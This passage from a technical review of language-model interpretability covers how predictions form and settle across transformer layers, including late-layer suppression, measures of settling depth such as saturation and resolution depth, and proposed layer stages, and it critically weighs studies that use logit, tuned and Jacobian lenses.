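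A standard analysis treats $\sigma$ as fixed when splitting a logit into contributions. In the same study, doing this for attention heads in GPT-2 Small led to an average error of about half the average size of the true direct effect. Such an analysis would show almost no contribution from an entropy neuron.

*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) concludes that entropy neurons inhibit copying from the context. In models with up to 8 billion parameters, removing the neurons' normal influence changed whether the model relied on the prompt or on knowledge from training when the two conflicted. Rescaling all the logits by the same factor could not change which answer ranks first, so the neurons probably also have small effects on particular tokens. The study covers only neurons in the last layer and doesn't explain why they have this role.

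### When late layers lower the correct answer

Suppression can cause errors as well as remove noise. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) argues that suppression is why some models fail to count letters. The researchers gave Llama, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answers were split evenly between 1, 2 and 3, and the models had to answer with the next token. Their accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma mostly answered "1", while Llama's answers were spread almost evenly.

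Information about the letter count was present inside the models. The researchers trained a linear classifier for each letter and tested it on words left out of its training. The classifiers recovered the count from the state at the word's last token with over 80% accuracy at most layers, even when the model went on to answer incorrectly. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, so some of the information was lost or harder to read there.

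To find where the correct answer loses, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens to about 100 prompts that the model got wrong. They tracked the probability of the model's eventual answer minus that of the correct one:

$$\Delta_p=P(\text{model's answer})-P(\text{correct answer})$$

The gap widened mainly at the end of the network:

| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last MLP | 4 points | negligible |
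| Last attention layer | 9 points | 0.2 points |
| Last MLP | 8 points | 7.5 points |

These figures don't show whether the model suppressed the correct answer or promoted the wrong one. If the last MLP raised "1" from 0.3 to 0.4 by taking probability only from unrelated tokens, the gap would widen by 10 points even though the correct count lost nothing. Some widening is also unavoidable in this sample. The researchers chose prompts that the model got wrong, so its answer must end with a higher probability than the correct one. If the lens gives both answers little probability in earlier layers, the gap has to open late, whatever caused the mistake.

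Datta and colleagues provide some causal evidence from activation patching. They patched states from a source prompt into a target prompt with a different word or letter, such as "ada" instead of "apple". Patching one late head in Qwen2.5-3B, L32 H4, reduced the preference for the source prompt's answer by 10–15% of the gap between the runs, instead of increasing it. They place this head in the last layer, but the model has 36 layers, so the label "L32" suggests that it is a few layers earlier.

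This test also used only pairs in which the model favoured the correct count on the source prompt. It shows that a late head can oppose a correct answer, as head 7 does in GPT-2 Small, but not that this head causes the mistakes on other prompts. A more direct test would remove the late components on failed prompts and check whether the model then predicts the correct count. There is therefore stronger evidence that the models fail to use information they contain than that suppression is the reason.

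Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters showed the same late widening. So did versions trained to follow instructions, which were around 40% accurate. All of the models had to answer in a single forward pass, without first spelling out the word.

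## When a prediction counts as settled

Late layers can still raise or lower the probability of a leading candidate, so the depth at which a prediction settles depends on how "settled" is defined. Researchers use several definitions, and the same prediction can settle early under one and late under another.

The simplest measure is the first layer at which the model's final choice reaches a given rank, such as the top ten or first place, under a lens. Gupta and colleagues use this measure for parts of speech and for multi-token answers. The token may drop below that rank in a later layer.

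Saturation is stricter, because the top token must stay the same through the last layer. If $\hat v^{\ell}$ is the lens's top token after layer $\ell$, the saturation layer is

$$\ell^{*}=\min\{\ell:\ \hat v^{k}=\hat v^{L}\ \text{for all}\ k\ge\ell\}$$

Prediction depth is another name for the same quantity. The term comes from research on image classifiers, and Belrose and colleagues applied it to language models using the tuned lens. Studies of saturation mostly use the logit lens, so the two terms often refer to measurements made with different readouts.

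Resolution depth, which Riccio and Maturo introduced, ignores ranks. It follows the surprisal of the word that actually comes next in the text, whether or not the model predicted it. Let $s_i$ be the word's surprisal under the lens after layer $i$, with $s_0$ for the reading before the first layer. (For a word of several tokens, the surprisals of its tokens are added.) Then

$$D=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{L}v_i\,|s_i-s_{i-1}|}{\sum_{i=1}^{L}|s_i-s_{i-1}|},\qquad v_i=\frac{i-\frac12}{L}$$

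Each $v_i$ is the midpoint of layer $i$ on a scale from 0 to 1, so $D$ is the average depth of the changes, weighted by their size. If the changes are spread evenly over the layers, $D$ is 0.5. Riccio and Maturo also tried using the depth at which 90% of the change is complete. This depth was in the last fifth of the network for 60–89% of words, depending on the model, so it distinguished poorly between words.

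### Two words with the same endpoints

Suppose a model has four layers, and the surprisal of two words falls from 9 bits to 1 bit:

| Surprisal in bits | Before layer 1 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word A | 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Word B | 9 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 1 |

The midpoints of the layers are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, and both words change by 8 bits in total:

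$$D_A=\frac{0.125\times7+0.875\times1}{8}\approx0.22$$

$$D_B=\frac{0.125\times2+0.375\times1+0.875\times5}{8}\approx0.63$$

A therefore settles early and B late by resolution depth, but saturation can reverse this order. A has a probability of 0.25 after each of layers 1 to 3, so if another token has 0.30 after those layers, A ranks first only from layer 4. B has a probability of 0.008 after layer 1, but it already ranks first there if every other token has a lower probability.

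| Measure | Word A | Word B |
|---|---|---|
| First layer in the top five | 1 | 1 |
| First layer in first place | 4 | 1 |
| Saturation layer | 4 | 1 |
| Resolution depth | 0.22 | 0.63 |

If A had also briefly ranked first at layer 2, the first layer where it led would be 2, but its saturation layer would still be 4. The right measure depends on the question. The saturation layer is the earliest layer from which the lens always shows the final top token, which matters for stopping a model early to save computation. Resolution depth describes when a particular word's probability changed.

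### How late the top token settles

*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) used the logit lens to measure saturation in six open models as they generated text from nine prompts. In five of the models, more than half of the tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers. The share ranged from 33% in Llama 3.1 8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B. The entropy of the lens's distribution fell around the middle of the network, so probability became concentrated on fewer tokens well before the leading token stopped changing.

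Repetition in the generated text may partly explain the low figure for Llama, the only model in the study that wasn't trained further after pretraining. Hu always picked the most probable token, and in one run of 2,048 tokens Llama fell into a loop and used only 45 distinct tokens. Predicting the next token of a loop may take fewer layers than predicting ordinary text.

The logit lens can also make one model appear to settle on a prediction in a later layer than another. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) applied the lens to sentence openings that people had completed, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". The final probabilities of GPT-2 Small and Pythia 160M were strongly correlated (0.92), but the probability of people's answers changed sharply at the last layer in GPT-2 and rose gradually in Pythia. The researchers suspect that the geometry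 of Pythia's embeddings is responsible. If so, the lens would show predictions forming at different depths in the two models even if their layers did much the same computation.

Belrose and colleagues tested whether the questions a model learns later in training also have greater prediction depth. They used saved copies of Pythia 12B to find when in training its answer to each multiple-choice question stopped changing. Under the tuned lens, questions learned later tended to have greater prediction depth, with rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.66 across 11 tasks. The relationship was weaker under the logit lens in eight of those tasks. On a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens, so the choice of lens can reverse a conclusion about which examples need more layers.

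A definition can also compare whole distributions instead of tracking one token. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence, to find the first layer at which the logit lens's distribution is close enough to the final one. That layer counts even if the distribution moves away again in later layers, so this definition resembles a first crossing more than saturation.

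Chen and colleagues count how many tokens in a model's answer settle only in about the last 15% of layers. On difficult mathematics and science questions, answers with a larger share of these tokens were more often correct. The correlation averaged 0.69 across 32 combinations of model and test, and was negative in two of them. However, they sorted the answers into five groups and correlated the group averages, which usually gives much higher values than correlating individual answers.

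### The top tokens settle in order of rank

The lower ranks can keep changing after the top token has settled. *Looking Beyond the Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2025) extends saturation to these ranks. Rank $k$ saturates at the first layer from which the same token keeps that rank through the final layer. In one example from GPT-2 XL, "toy" settled in first place at layer 44 of 48, "ball" in second place at layer 45 and "ribbon" in third place at layer 46.

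The researchers applied the logit lens to 60,000 tokens of news text and kept the positions where the top token settled within the first 85% of the layers. On average, higher ranks settled earlier. To measure how consistent the order was at each position, they compared every pair of ranks that settled before the last layer. If $C$ is the number of pairs in which the higher rank settled first, and $N$ is the number of all other pairs, including ties, then

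$$\tau=\frac{C-N}{C+N}$$

A value of 1 means that the ranks always settled in order. The average for GPT-2 XL was 0.187, so about 59% of pairs were in order. An image model and a speech model gave similar values, 0.149 and 0.210. The ranks therefore tend to settle in order, but with many exceptions.

A GPT-2 XL with random weights also showed the tendency, with an average of 0.082, which means about 54% of pairs were in order. This model is untrained, so a learned strategy can't explain its result.

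The definition of saturation probably explains part of why first place tends to settle before second. When a new token takes first place and the previous top token drops to second, both ranks change at once, so second place can rarely settle before first. The spacing of the scores may also contribute. Among many random scores drawn from a bell curve, the gap between the top two is on average about twice the gap between second and third. Small changes in late layers can therefore reorder the lower ranks more easily than replace the top token.

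The paper's statistical test doesn't rule out these explanations. It compared the results with randomly shuffled saturation layers, and shuffling also removes any order that follows from the definition or from the gaps. The difference between the trained and untrained models is better evidence of something learned, but it is small.

Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the model works through a series of tasks. It determines the top token, then switches abruptly to determining the second while keeping the first fixed. They think this challenges the view that layers gradually refine a prediction.

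A classifier trained to tell from a state which of five tasks the model was working on was right 91.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Its training data was balanced so that it couldn't rely on the layer number. But in the untrained model, a classifier for three tasks was right 86.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. Since that model isn't choosing tokens in any useful sense, the classifier may be detecting something simpler, such as how far the top token is ahead of the others.

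The researchers also tried to make predictions settle earlier. In one text, GPT-2 XL predicted "artist" after both "wanted" and "the", but the prediction settled at layer 25 after "wanted" and at layer 40 after "the". When the researchers copied the state at "wanted" after layer 25 into the input of layer 26 at "the", the prediction at "the" settled at layer 26. Across 200 such pairs, states from the saturation layer or later often made the prediction settle immediately, while states from earlier layers almost never did.

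This shows that the copied state is enough to make the prediction settle, but that could happen without a switch. A state from the saturation layer already ranks "artist" first, while the state from the layer before ranks another token first, so copying the lead itself could produce the same abrupt difference. A better test would be to copy states in which "artist" leads by a similar margin but later loses first place. If there is a switch, those states shouldn't make the prediction settle.

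When the trained model's top token was wrong, its second token was correct 32% of the time if that token had settled at least seven layers before the output, and 17% of the time if it settled in the last layer. This is consistent with the model doing useful computation on the second token, but the difference could also arise because tokens settle early more often where the text is easier to predict.

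### Resolution depth and human reading times

Kuribayashi and colleagues found that surprisal from middle layers often predicted reading times better than surprisal from the last layer. They chose one layer for each dataset, whereas Riccio and Maturo assigned a depth to each word.

The study used eight collections of English reading data, with 81,957 words in the main analysis, and ten GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models. The researchers first fitted a regression that predicted reading times from many properties, including the word's length, frequency and final surprisal, the entropy of the prediction, the size of the change across layers, and the surprisal at the best single earlier layer. They then added the resolution depth of the word and of the word before it, and tested the regression's predictions on texts not used to fit it.

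This improved the predictions by 0.26 millinats (thousandths of a nat) per word, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.40. That is about a third of the gain from entropy and 2% of the gain from final surprisal. The preceding word's resolution depth contributed more to the improvement than the word's own. For GPT-2 models on a collection of Guardian articles called OneStop, when a word's resolution depth was one standard deviation higher, readers took 0.6–1.3% longer to move past it and 1.1–1.6% longer to move past the next word.

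The result depends on the measure. Prediction depth gave no improvement, and neither did the depth of the largest single drop in surprisal.

Two controls tested whether the gain comes from what trained models do across their layers:

| Networks | Lens | Gain in millinats per word |
|---|---|---|
| Ten trained models | tuned | 0.26 |
| The same models, with the earlier layers shuffled | tuned | −0.02 |
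| Ten trained models | logit | 0.22 |
| Four untrained networks | logit | −0.03 |

Shuffling the layers shows that the gain depends on the order of the readings. The untrained networks are a weaker control because no tuned lenses exist for them and because, unlike the tuned lens gain, the logit lens gain almost disappears without the reading taken before the first layer.

The gain might also come from something other than timing. Some of it could come from combining the predictions of several layers, which may match readers' expectations better than any single layer does. A word's average surprisal across the layers does not depend on the order of the middle layers, yet it improved the predictions by 0.14 on its own. Adding resolution depth to this average improved them by only another 0.10, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.067).

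The gain also varied greatly between collections. Removing OneStop reduced the gain for GPT-2 models from 0.36 to 0.02, and removing Natural Stories, a set of ten edited stories, reduced the gain for Pythia models from 0.18 to 0.07. Because the pooled figure gives larger collections more weight, Riccio and Maturo also ran a random-effects analysis, which treats the eight collections as a sample of all those researchers might have used. The average gain in this analysis was 0.07, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.56 (p = 0.37).

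Part of the reason is that adding two predictors makes a regression less accurate on new text unless they carry enough information, especially when the dataset is small. Shuffled resolution depth has the same disadvantage, so it is a fairer baseline. Unshuffled resolution depth did better than this baseline in seven of the eight collections, and the random-effects average difference was 0.23, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.44. Resolution depth therefore seems to contain some information about reading times, but too little to expect it to improve predictions for a new set of texts.

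### Whether function words settle early or late

Gupta and colleagues found that function words settle early. They grouped predicted words by part of speech and used the tuned lens to find the layer where each word first became the top prediction. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, the average was about layer 5 for determiners such as "the" and close to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. The pattern was similar when they measured the last time a word became the top prediction, so brief early leads don't explain it. Chen and colleagues saw the same tendency in an answer from GPT-OSS-120B, where words like "and" and "is" often settled early and tokens after "=" settled late.

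Riccio and Maturo found a slight difference in the opposite direction. They divided words into ten groups by final surprisal and, within each group, compared the 20% of words with the highest resolution depth to the 20% with the lowest. The late words were more often function words in 60 of 80 combinations of model and collection. The median share of function words was 55% among the late words and 50% among the early ones.

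Both results can be true, partly because only the second study compared words of similar surprisal. Here is an invented example in which function words are earlier overall but later at each level of surprisal:

| | Function words | Content words |
|---|---|---|
| Low surprisal | 80 words, average depth 0.35 | 20 words, average depth 0.30 |
| High surprisal | 20 words, average depth 0.55 | 80 words, average depth 0.50 |
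| All words | average depth 0.39 | average depth 0.46 |

Function words resolve earlier overall because most of them are easy to predict, and predictable words resolve earlier. In the real data, resolution depth also increased with final surprisal in 79 of the 80 combinations. But the correlation never exceeded 0.44, so matching alone probably can't explain a difference of 15 layers.

The choice of measure could explain much of the rest. The tuned lens often ranks common tokens first in early layers. When the final prediction is "the", that token may therefore rank first from an early layer onward, even though most of its rise in probability comes much later, as with word B above.

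Common words also start with a lower surprisal, which can raise their resolution depth. Suppose a function word has a surprisal of 5, 5, 5, 4 and 3 bits across the five readings of a four-layer model, and a content word has 15, 8, 5, 4 and 3 bits. Their surprisals are identical from layer 2 onward. But the function word has a resolution depth of 0.75 and the content word one of 0.29, because the content word's surprisal also dropped sharply in the first two layers. Riccio and Maturo matched the words in this comparison on final surprisal, not starting surprisal.

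The studies also cover different words. Gupta and colleagues followed words that the model predicted, while Riccio and Maturo followed the words in the text, including ones to which the model gave a low probability. Riccio and Maturo also count verbs such as "have" and "was" as function words, whereas Gupta and colleagues' function words are determiners and prepositions.

A word's type may matter less than its context. Among OneStop words of middling surprisal, "and", "in" and "of" were some of the most common late words for GPT-2 XL, and "has", "is" and "was" were some of the most common early ones. "The" was common in both groups. Riccio and Maturo suggest that late words often begin a phrase, where the nearby words allow several options and the choice depends on the wider context.

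*Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) also found that the order in which token types settle can change. It studied models that apply the same layers repeatedly until the state stops changing. Spaces needed the fewest repetitions in both experiments. Numerals needed the most in simple stories, but words needed the most in educational web pages. The paper attributes this difference to the texts, since the stories contain simple arithmetic, while numbers on web pages often can't be worked out from context. The experiments also differed in scale, which could have contributed.

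Researchers could separate these explanations by calculating both measures for the same words in the same model. They would need to use only words the model predicted correctly, and match function words with other words on starting and final surprisal. If function words still reached first place much earlier, differences in predictability would not explain Gupta and colleagues' result. If function words no longer had a higher resolution depth, their lower starting surprisal would be a likely reason for Riccio and Maturo's result.

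## Whether the layers divide into stages

Individual tokens settle at different depths, but averages over many tokens change in a regular way from the first layer to the last. Several research groups have divided this change into stages with different functions. Since anyone can cut a gradual trend into parts and name them, a claim that a model has stages needs four kinds of support:

- Researchers find the boundaries with a stated rule, ideally one that could also find no boundary.
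- The layers on the two sides of a boundary do different things.
- Methods with different assumptions place the boundary at a similar depth.
- Changing the layers on one side has a different effect from making the same change on the other.

### Four stages and the deletion of layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues propose four stages:

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
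|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | Early heads attend mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build features of meaning from the context | Classifiers identify word senses best near the middle, while the logit lens still gives high entropy |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn the features into candidate next tokens | Prediction neurons become common and entropy falls |
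| Residual sharpening | Remove features that no longer help | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons |

The proposal grew out of an experiment on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. The researchers deleted one layer or swapped two adjacent layers, then compared the model's predictions with the originals. The models kept 72–95% of their top predictions without any retraining.

Changes at the two ends did most of the harm. Deleting or swapping the first layer severely damaged every model's predictions and produced outputs with very high entropy. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, though not in GPT-2. Both changes did little harm in the middle layers, where swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that the order of some operations doesn't matter.

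The experiment distinguishes the ends of the network from the middle, but it doesn't distinguish feature engineering from prediction ensembling. The proposed boundary between these two stages is near the midpoint, inside the robust region. If the stages had to run in order, swapping layers across the boundary might do more harm than swapping layers within either stage. But each swap moves a layer by only one position, which might do little harm if the boundary is spread over several layers. Moving a whole block of layers from one stage into the other would be a stronger test.

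The first layer's importance is also weak evidence for detokenization. Removing that layer gives every later layer inputs unlike those in training, which could ruin the predictions regardless of where the model assembles words. Lad and colleagues themselves treat the first layer as an extension of the embedding that depends only on the current token, although some heads in GPT-2 Small's first layer already link "iens" to an earlier "␣sap". A head in an early layer of Pythia 2.8B provides more direct evidence. At the last piece of a long word such as "refurbishments", it attends most strongly to the first piece, which it doesn't do for unrelated tokens.

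There is some evidence for a change at the midpoint. In Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, the researchers compared MLPs' outputs after a swap with their usual outputs. In the feature engineering region, an MLP that ran one layer early produced an output closer to that of the MLP it replaced than to its own usual output. This resemblance fell sharply about halfway through the network, and MLPs in later layers mostly kept producing their usual output in the new position. The MLPs therefore seem to become more specialised, although the test gives little information about what they specialise in.

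The four-stage proposal has no rule for finding the boundaries between stages. Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries as approximate and add that several stages may share a layer and that individual tokens may follow different paths. The proposal is therefore best read as a summary of average trends.

### Three phases in the geometry of trained lenses

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni do state a rule in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*. They trained a tuned lens for every layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They treated the $k$ directions of the state that each lens's matrix changes most as the place where the layer keeps information about the next token.

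They then measured how similar these directions are in neighbouring layers:

$$\mathrm{RSS}_{\ell}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{r=1}^{k}\cos\theta_r$$

RSS stands for readout subspace similarity, and the $\theta_r$ are the angles between the two sets of directions after lining them up as closely as possible. RSS is 1 if the sets span the same space and 0 if they are entirely perpendicular. The floor and a wall of a room share one direction and are perpendicular in the other, so their RSS is 0.5.

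In all eight models, RSS rises in the early layers, stays nearly level and then falls. The researchers divide this curve into three phases:

| Phase | Average share of depth | Interpretation | Final token ranked first by the logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeding | 19.8% | Layers add several candidates | about 1% of positions |
| Overriding | 59.0% | One candidate gradually overtakes the others | 3–10% |
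| Convergence | 21.2% | Layers write the winner in the form that the unembedding reads | 30–50% |

The method assumes two boundaries. It splits the smoothed curve at the middle layer and draws a straight line between the ends of each half. The boundary in each half is the layer where the curve is furthest from the line. This rule returns three phases for almost any smooth hump. For example, a parabola has no stages, but the rule would divide it at 25% and 75% of its width, not far from the reported averages of about 20% and 79%. The rule also can't place a boundary at the midpoint, because both lines meet the curve there.

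Lombardo and colleagues checked that single-peaked curves fit the data well and that the boundaries moved little when they changed $k$. These checks show that the hump is real and reproducible, but a smooth hump without distinct phases would pass them too.

The finding on model depth is harder to explain as a product of the method. Of every ten additional layers, about nine went to the middle phase in Qwen2.5 and six in OLMo2, while the last phase gained none in Qwen2.5 and about one in OLMo2. If deeper models had the same curve stretched over more layers, all three phases would have grown in proportion. Some of the processing near the first and last layers therefore seems to need a nearly fixed number of layers, but the evidence comes from only two model families.

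The change in function at the boundaries is less clear. In the last phase, the average layer update becomes up to ten times as long, and MLPs contribute more than attention. But the share of positions where the trained lens ranks the final token first grows steadily through all three phases, so the lens's accuracy doesn't mark the boundaries. The study also lists its lack of causal interventions as a limitation.

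### The bands of the Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* divides Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers into three bands. Anthropic's researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers, numbering depth from 0 to 100, and compared the Jacobian lens's directions between every pair. The layers grouped into an early band, a long middle band and a short late band, with boundaries near depths 38 and 92.

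Several other statistics change at similar depths:

- Before 38, the lens's readouts are mostly noise. After that, each readout concentrates on a few tokens.
- In the middle band, the same top token often persists across neighbouring positions, which suggests that it represents a topic or an intermediate result and not the next token.
- Near 92, this persistence fades, and the lens's top tokens start to match the model's next token much more often.

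With 25 sampled layers, neighbouring measurements are about four points apart. The researchers acknowledge that this spacing makes the boundaries look sharper than they are, and that the change is more gradual in some models.

All of these statistics depend on the Jacobian lens. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, 2026) shows that the lens favours directions whose effects grow across layers, stay roughly constant across positions and are consistent between contexts. Some of the persistence in the middle band may therefore come from this preference. The preference can't fully explain the bands, because it is the same at every depth. But the early noise is weak evidence for a boundary, since "Japan" appeared at the "sushi" token a dozen layers earlier with the R-lens than with the Jacobian lens.

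The best evidence for the lower boundary comes from a test that doesn't use the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", the researchers replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. They varied the proportions and measured whether the resulting state was closer to that of one country or the other.

In early layers, the state changed roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about layer 38 onward, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other as the mixture passed a threshold. The switch didn't become noticeably sharper in later layers, although one would expect it to if every layer sharpened the distinction a little.

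This is evidence that the layers change function at a depth other measurements had already suggested. The experiment covers only sixteen pairs of countries, though, and mixed embeddings never occur in ordinary text. The earlier experiment that replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby" shows that the model uses what the lens displays in the middle band, but it doesn't test where the band begins.

### The proposals on one depth scale

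*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proposes another division, Mix–Compress–Refine. In the middle phase, attention heads concentrate on a single token, known as an attention sink, so they move little information between positions. This phase begins when extremely large values appear in the residual stream and ends when they disappear. *ShishuLM* (2025) places these boundaries at about 20% and 85% of the model's depth.

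The table aligns this division with the other three. The geometric boundaries are averages over eight models, and the four-stage boundaries are approximate.

| Depth | Four stages | Geometric phases | Jacobian lens | Mix–Compress–Refine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | detokenization, then feature engineering | seeding | noise | mixing |
| 20–38% | feature engineering | overriding | noise | compression |
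| 38–50% | feature engineering | overriding | abstract content | compression |
| 50–79% | prediction ensembling | overriding | abstract content | compression |
| 79–85% | prediction ensembling | convergence | abstract content | compression |
| 85–92% | ensembling, then sharpening | convergence | abstract content | refinement |
| 92–100% | sharpening | convergence | imminent output | refinement |

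All four proposals separate the last layers from the rest, at a boundary between 79% and 92% of the model's depth, a range of about four layers in a 32-layer model. Some change near the end is to be expected in any transformer, because the unembedding reads only the final state, so the model has to put its prediction into a form the unembedding can read by the last layer.

The proposals agree less about the earlier layers. The first part ends anywhere from the first few layers to 38% of the model's depth, and only the four-stage proposal has a boundary at the midpoint. The labels also refer to different things. "Compression" describes the whole set of states in a text, and a single token whose state vector has an extremely large norm can make that set look compressed. Compression may therefore be weak evidence of how the model forms predictions at other positions.

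Compression also depends on the architecture. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) found no clear compression phase in models with gated attention, which can scale down the output of attention. A language model can therefore work without this phase.

Even a clear boundary in the averages may not apply to individual tokens. In gpt-oss-20B, Hu found that half of the tokens settled after 87% of the layers, but a small share settled much earlier.

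### A change halfway through

The strongest causal evidence is for a boundary at the midpoint. Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at every position up to a chosen point in the text, then measured how much the model's computation changed at later positions. It changed strongly when the skipped layer was in the first half of the network, but hardly at all when the layer was in the second half, except for a few layers at the very top.

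The late layers were still important for the current prediction. Skipping late layers at all positions affected the output about as much as skipping early ones. The first half of the layers therefore produces information that later positions use, while the second half mostly helps predict the next token at its own position.

Other measurements change at about the same depth. Each layer's contribution becomes smaller relative to the state it receives, and layer outputs start to reinforce the state instead of opposing it. The logit lens's distribution begins to approach the model's final distribution. A change in function, some agreement between methods and causal evidence thus support the boundary. The main weaknesses of this evidence are that the researchers located the boundary by inspecting graphs and that most of the results come from ten mathematical word problems.

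Anthropic's results fit this division loosely. The researchers identified attention heads that pass the lens's content between positions, most of them in the first half of the middle band (roughly 38–65% of the depth). Removing these heads changed much of the lens's content but altered the model's top prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. The geometric study found no boundary at the midpoint, but its rule could not have detected one there.

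In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) looked for the depth at which attention stops mattering. In Pythia 410M, they switched off attention's output from a chosen layer onward at all positions except the last, then measured how the model's confidence changed at two of the affected positions. Starting at a later layer generally had a smaller effect, and the pattern differed between the two positions.

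This is weak evidence for a boundary. Starting at layer 5 of 24 switches off attention in far more layers than starting at layer 20, so a later start would probably have a smaller effect even if every layer did the same work. Switching off the same number of layers at each depth would be a fairer test. The study reports results for only two prompts and doesn't set a threshold for when attention stops mattering.

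### Whether deeper models and harder problems add stages

If each stage does a particular job, a deeper model might add new stages or use more layers for the existing ones. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the states of Qwen2.5 14B from those of Qwen2.5 1.5B. Each layer of the larger model matched best with the layer at the same relative depth in the smaller one. They conclude that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers.

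This result and the finding that mainly the middle phase grows could both be true, though they seem to conflict. If a 28-layer model had phases of 5, 18 and 5 layers, and a 48-layer model had phases of 7, 36 and 5, the boundaries would be at 18% and 82% of the depth in the small model and at 15% and 90% in the large one. Corresponding layers would differ by at most about eight percentage points in relative depth, which would be easy to miss in a broad diagonal pattern.

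Csordás and colleagues also tested whether models use later layers for harder problems. They calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by how much each layer affects later positions. The score didn't rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of steps in factual questions. With only 20 examples per level, the test could have missed a small effect. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) similarly found that the share of layers that models used effectively stayed about the same as models grew, and that it was not significantly higher in models trained to write out long chains of reasoning.

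Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that models use their depth flexibly, because function words reach the top rank in earlier layers than content words. The studies measure different things. Even if every layer always did the same kind of work, an easy token could reach the top rank early because it needs less of that work.

A fixed schedule may also result from how large models are trained. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems, the models did use later layers for later steps. The effect was larger when the models didn't have to predict the questions, whose wording is often unpredictable.

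### Gradual refinement and specialised circuits

There are two alternatives to the idea of stages. In the refinement account, each layer slightly improves the same prediction, so many layers do similar work. In the circuit account, specialised components carry out different steps in a particular order. For example, the head in GPT-2 Small that suppresses "love" can only do so after earlier layers have predicted it.

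Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, found evidence for a form of refinement. They measured the angle by which each layer of Pythia 410M turns the state. The first and last layers turned it by nearly 90°, while most middle layers turned it by similar, much smaller angles. This pattern held for 99.6% of tokens, and the exceptions they checked were the first tokens of documents. In deeper Pythia models, the middle layers turned the state by smaller angles, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers.

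The researchers then asked how depth affects the loss, which is the model's average surprisal on text. They fitted a formula to about 200 results from DeepMind's Chinchilla models. It adds up separate terms for the number of entries in the state, the amount of training data and the number of layers, plus the loss that remains however large the model is. With $\ell$ for the number of layers, the depth term is

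$$L_{\text{depth}}=c\,\ell^{-\alpha}$$

where $c$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. The exponent $\alpha$ was 1.2, with an uncertainty of 0.3, so doubling the number of layers roughly halves the part of the loss that depends on depth.

Liu and colleagues explain this by averaging. If many layers estimate the same correction with independent errors, the mean squared error falls in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Neighbouring updates in Pythia were only weakly related, which fits averaging better than layers following one smooth path, though such a path could produce a similar curve.

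The angles are good evidence that the first and last layers differ from the rest. They are weaker evidence that the middle layers all do the same work, because two layers can turn the state by the same amount but in different directions and for different reasons. The angles also don't show the midpoint change seen in Llama 3.1 70B, possibly because the models differ.

The models tolerate missing and swapped layers, which also seems to favour refinement but doesn't rule out circuits. When Csordás and colleagues removed one layer's contribution from the input of each later layer separately, they found a small number of strongly dependent pairs of layers, and these were not always close together. Swapping layers 10 and 11 would not change the order of the steps in a circuit that uses layers 10 and 20. Csordás and colleagues also note that mathematics is the main exception to this tolerance in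 studies that skip or reorder layers. A test on ordinary text can therefore give high average scores without covering the tasks that depend most on a sequence of steps.

Both accounts can be true of the same model. Most layers may make small, partly interchangeable improvements to most predictions, while some predictions also depend on a few components acting in order. Stages would then be ranges of layers where certain kinds of components are more common, with gradual boundaries between them.

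### Models that repeat their layers

Looped models run the same group of layers several times before making a prediction, so researchers can use them to test whether stages depend on a layer's position in the whole computation or within the loop.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, measured how broadly attention spreads over earlier tokens in four looped models. In each model, the pattern repeated with every loop. Some repetition is unavoidable, since every loop uses the same weights and the states often change less and less from one loop to the next.

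A single loop often resembled a whole ordinary model. Ouro 1.4B learned a pattern like that of the Llama models, even though its developers trained it with loops from the start. Another looped model, Parcae, resembled a version of itself trained with only one pass. In a Llama model that researchers had converted to use loops, the layers before and after the loop kept the first and last stages, and only the middle stages repeated.

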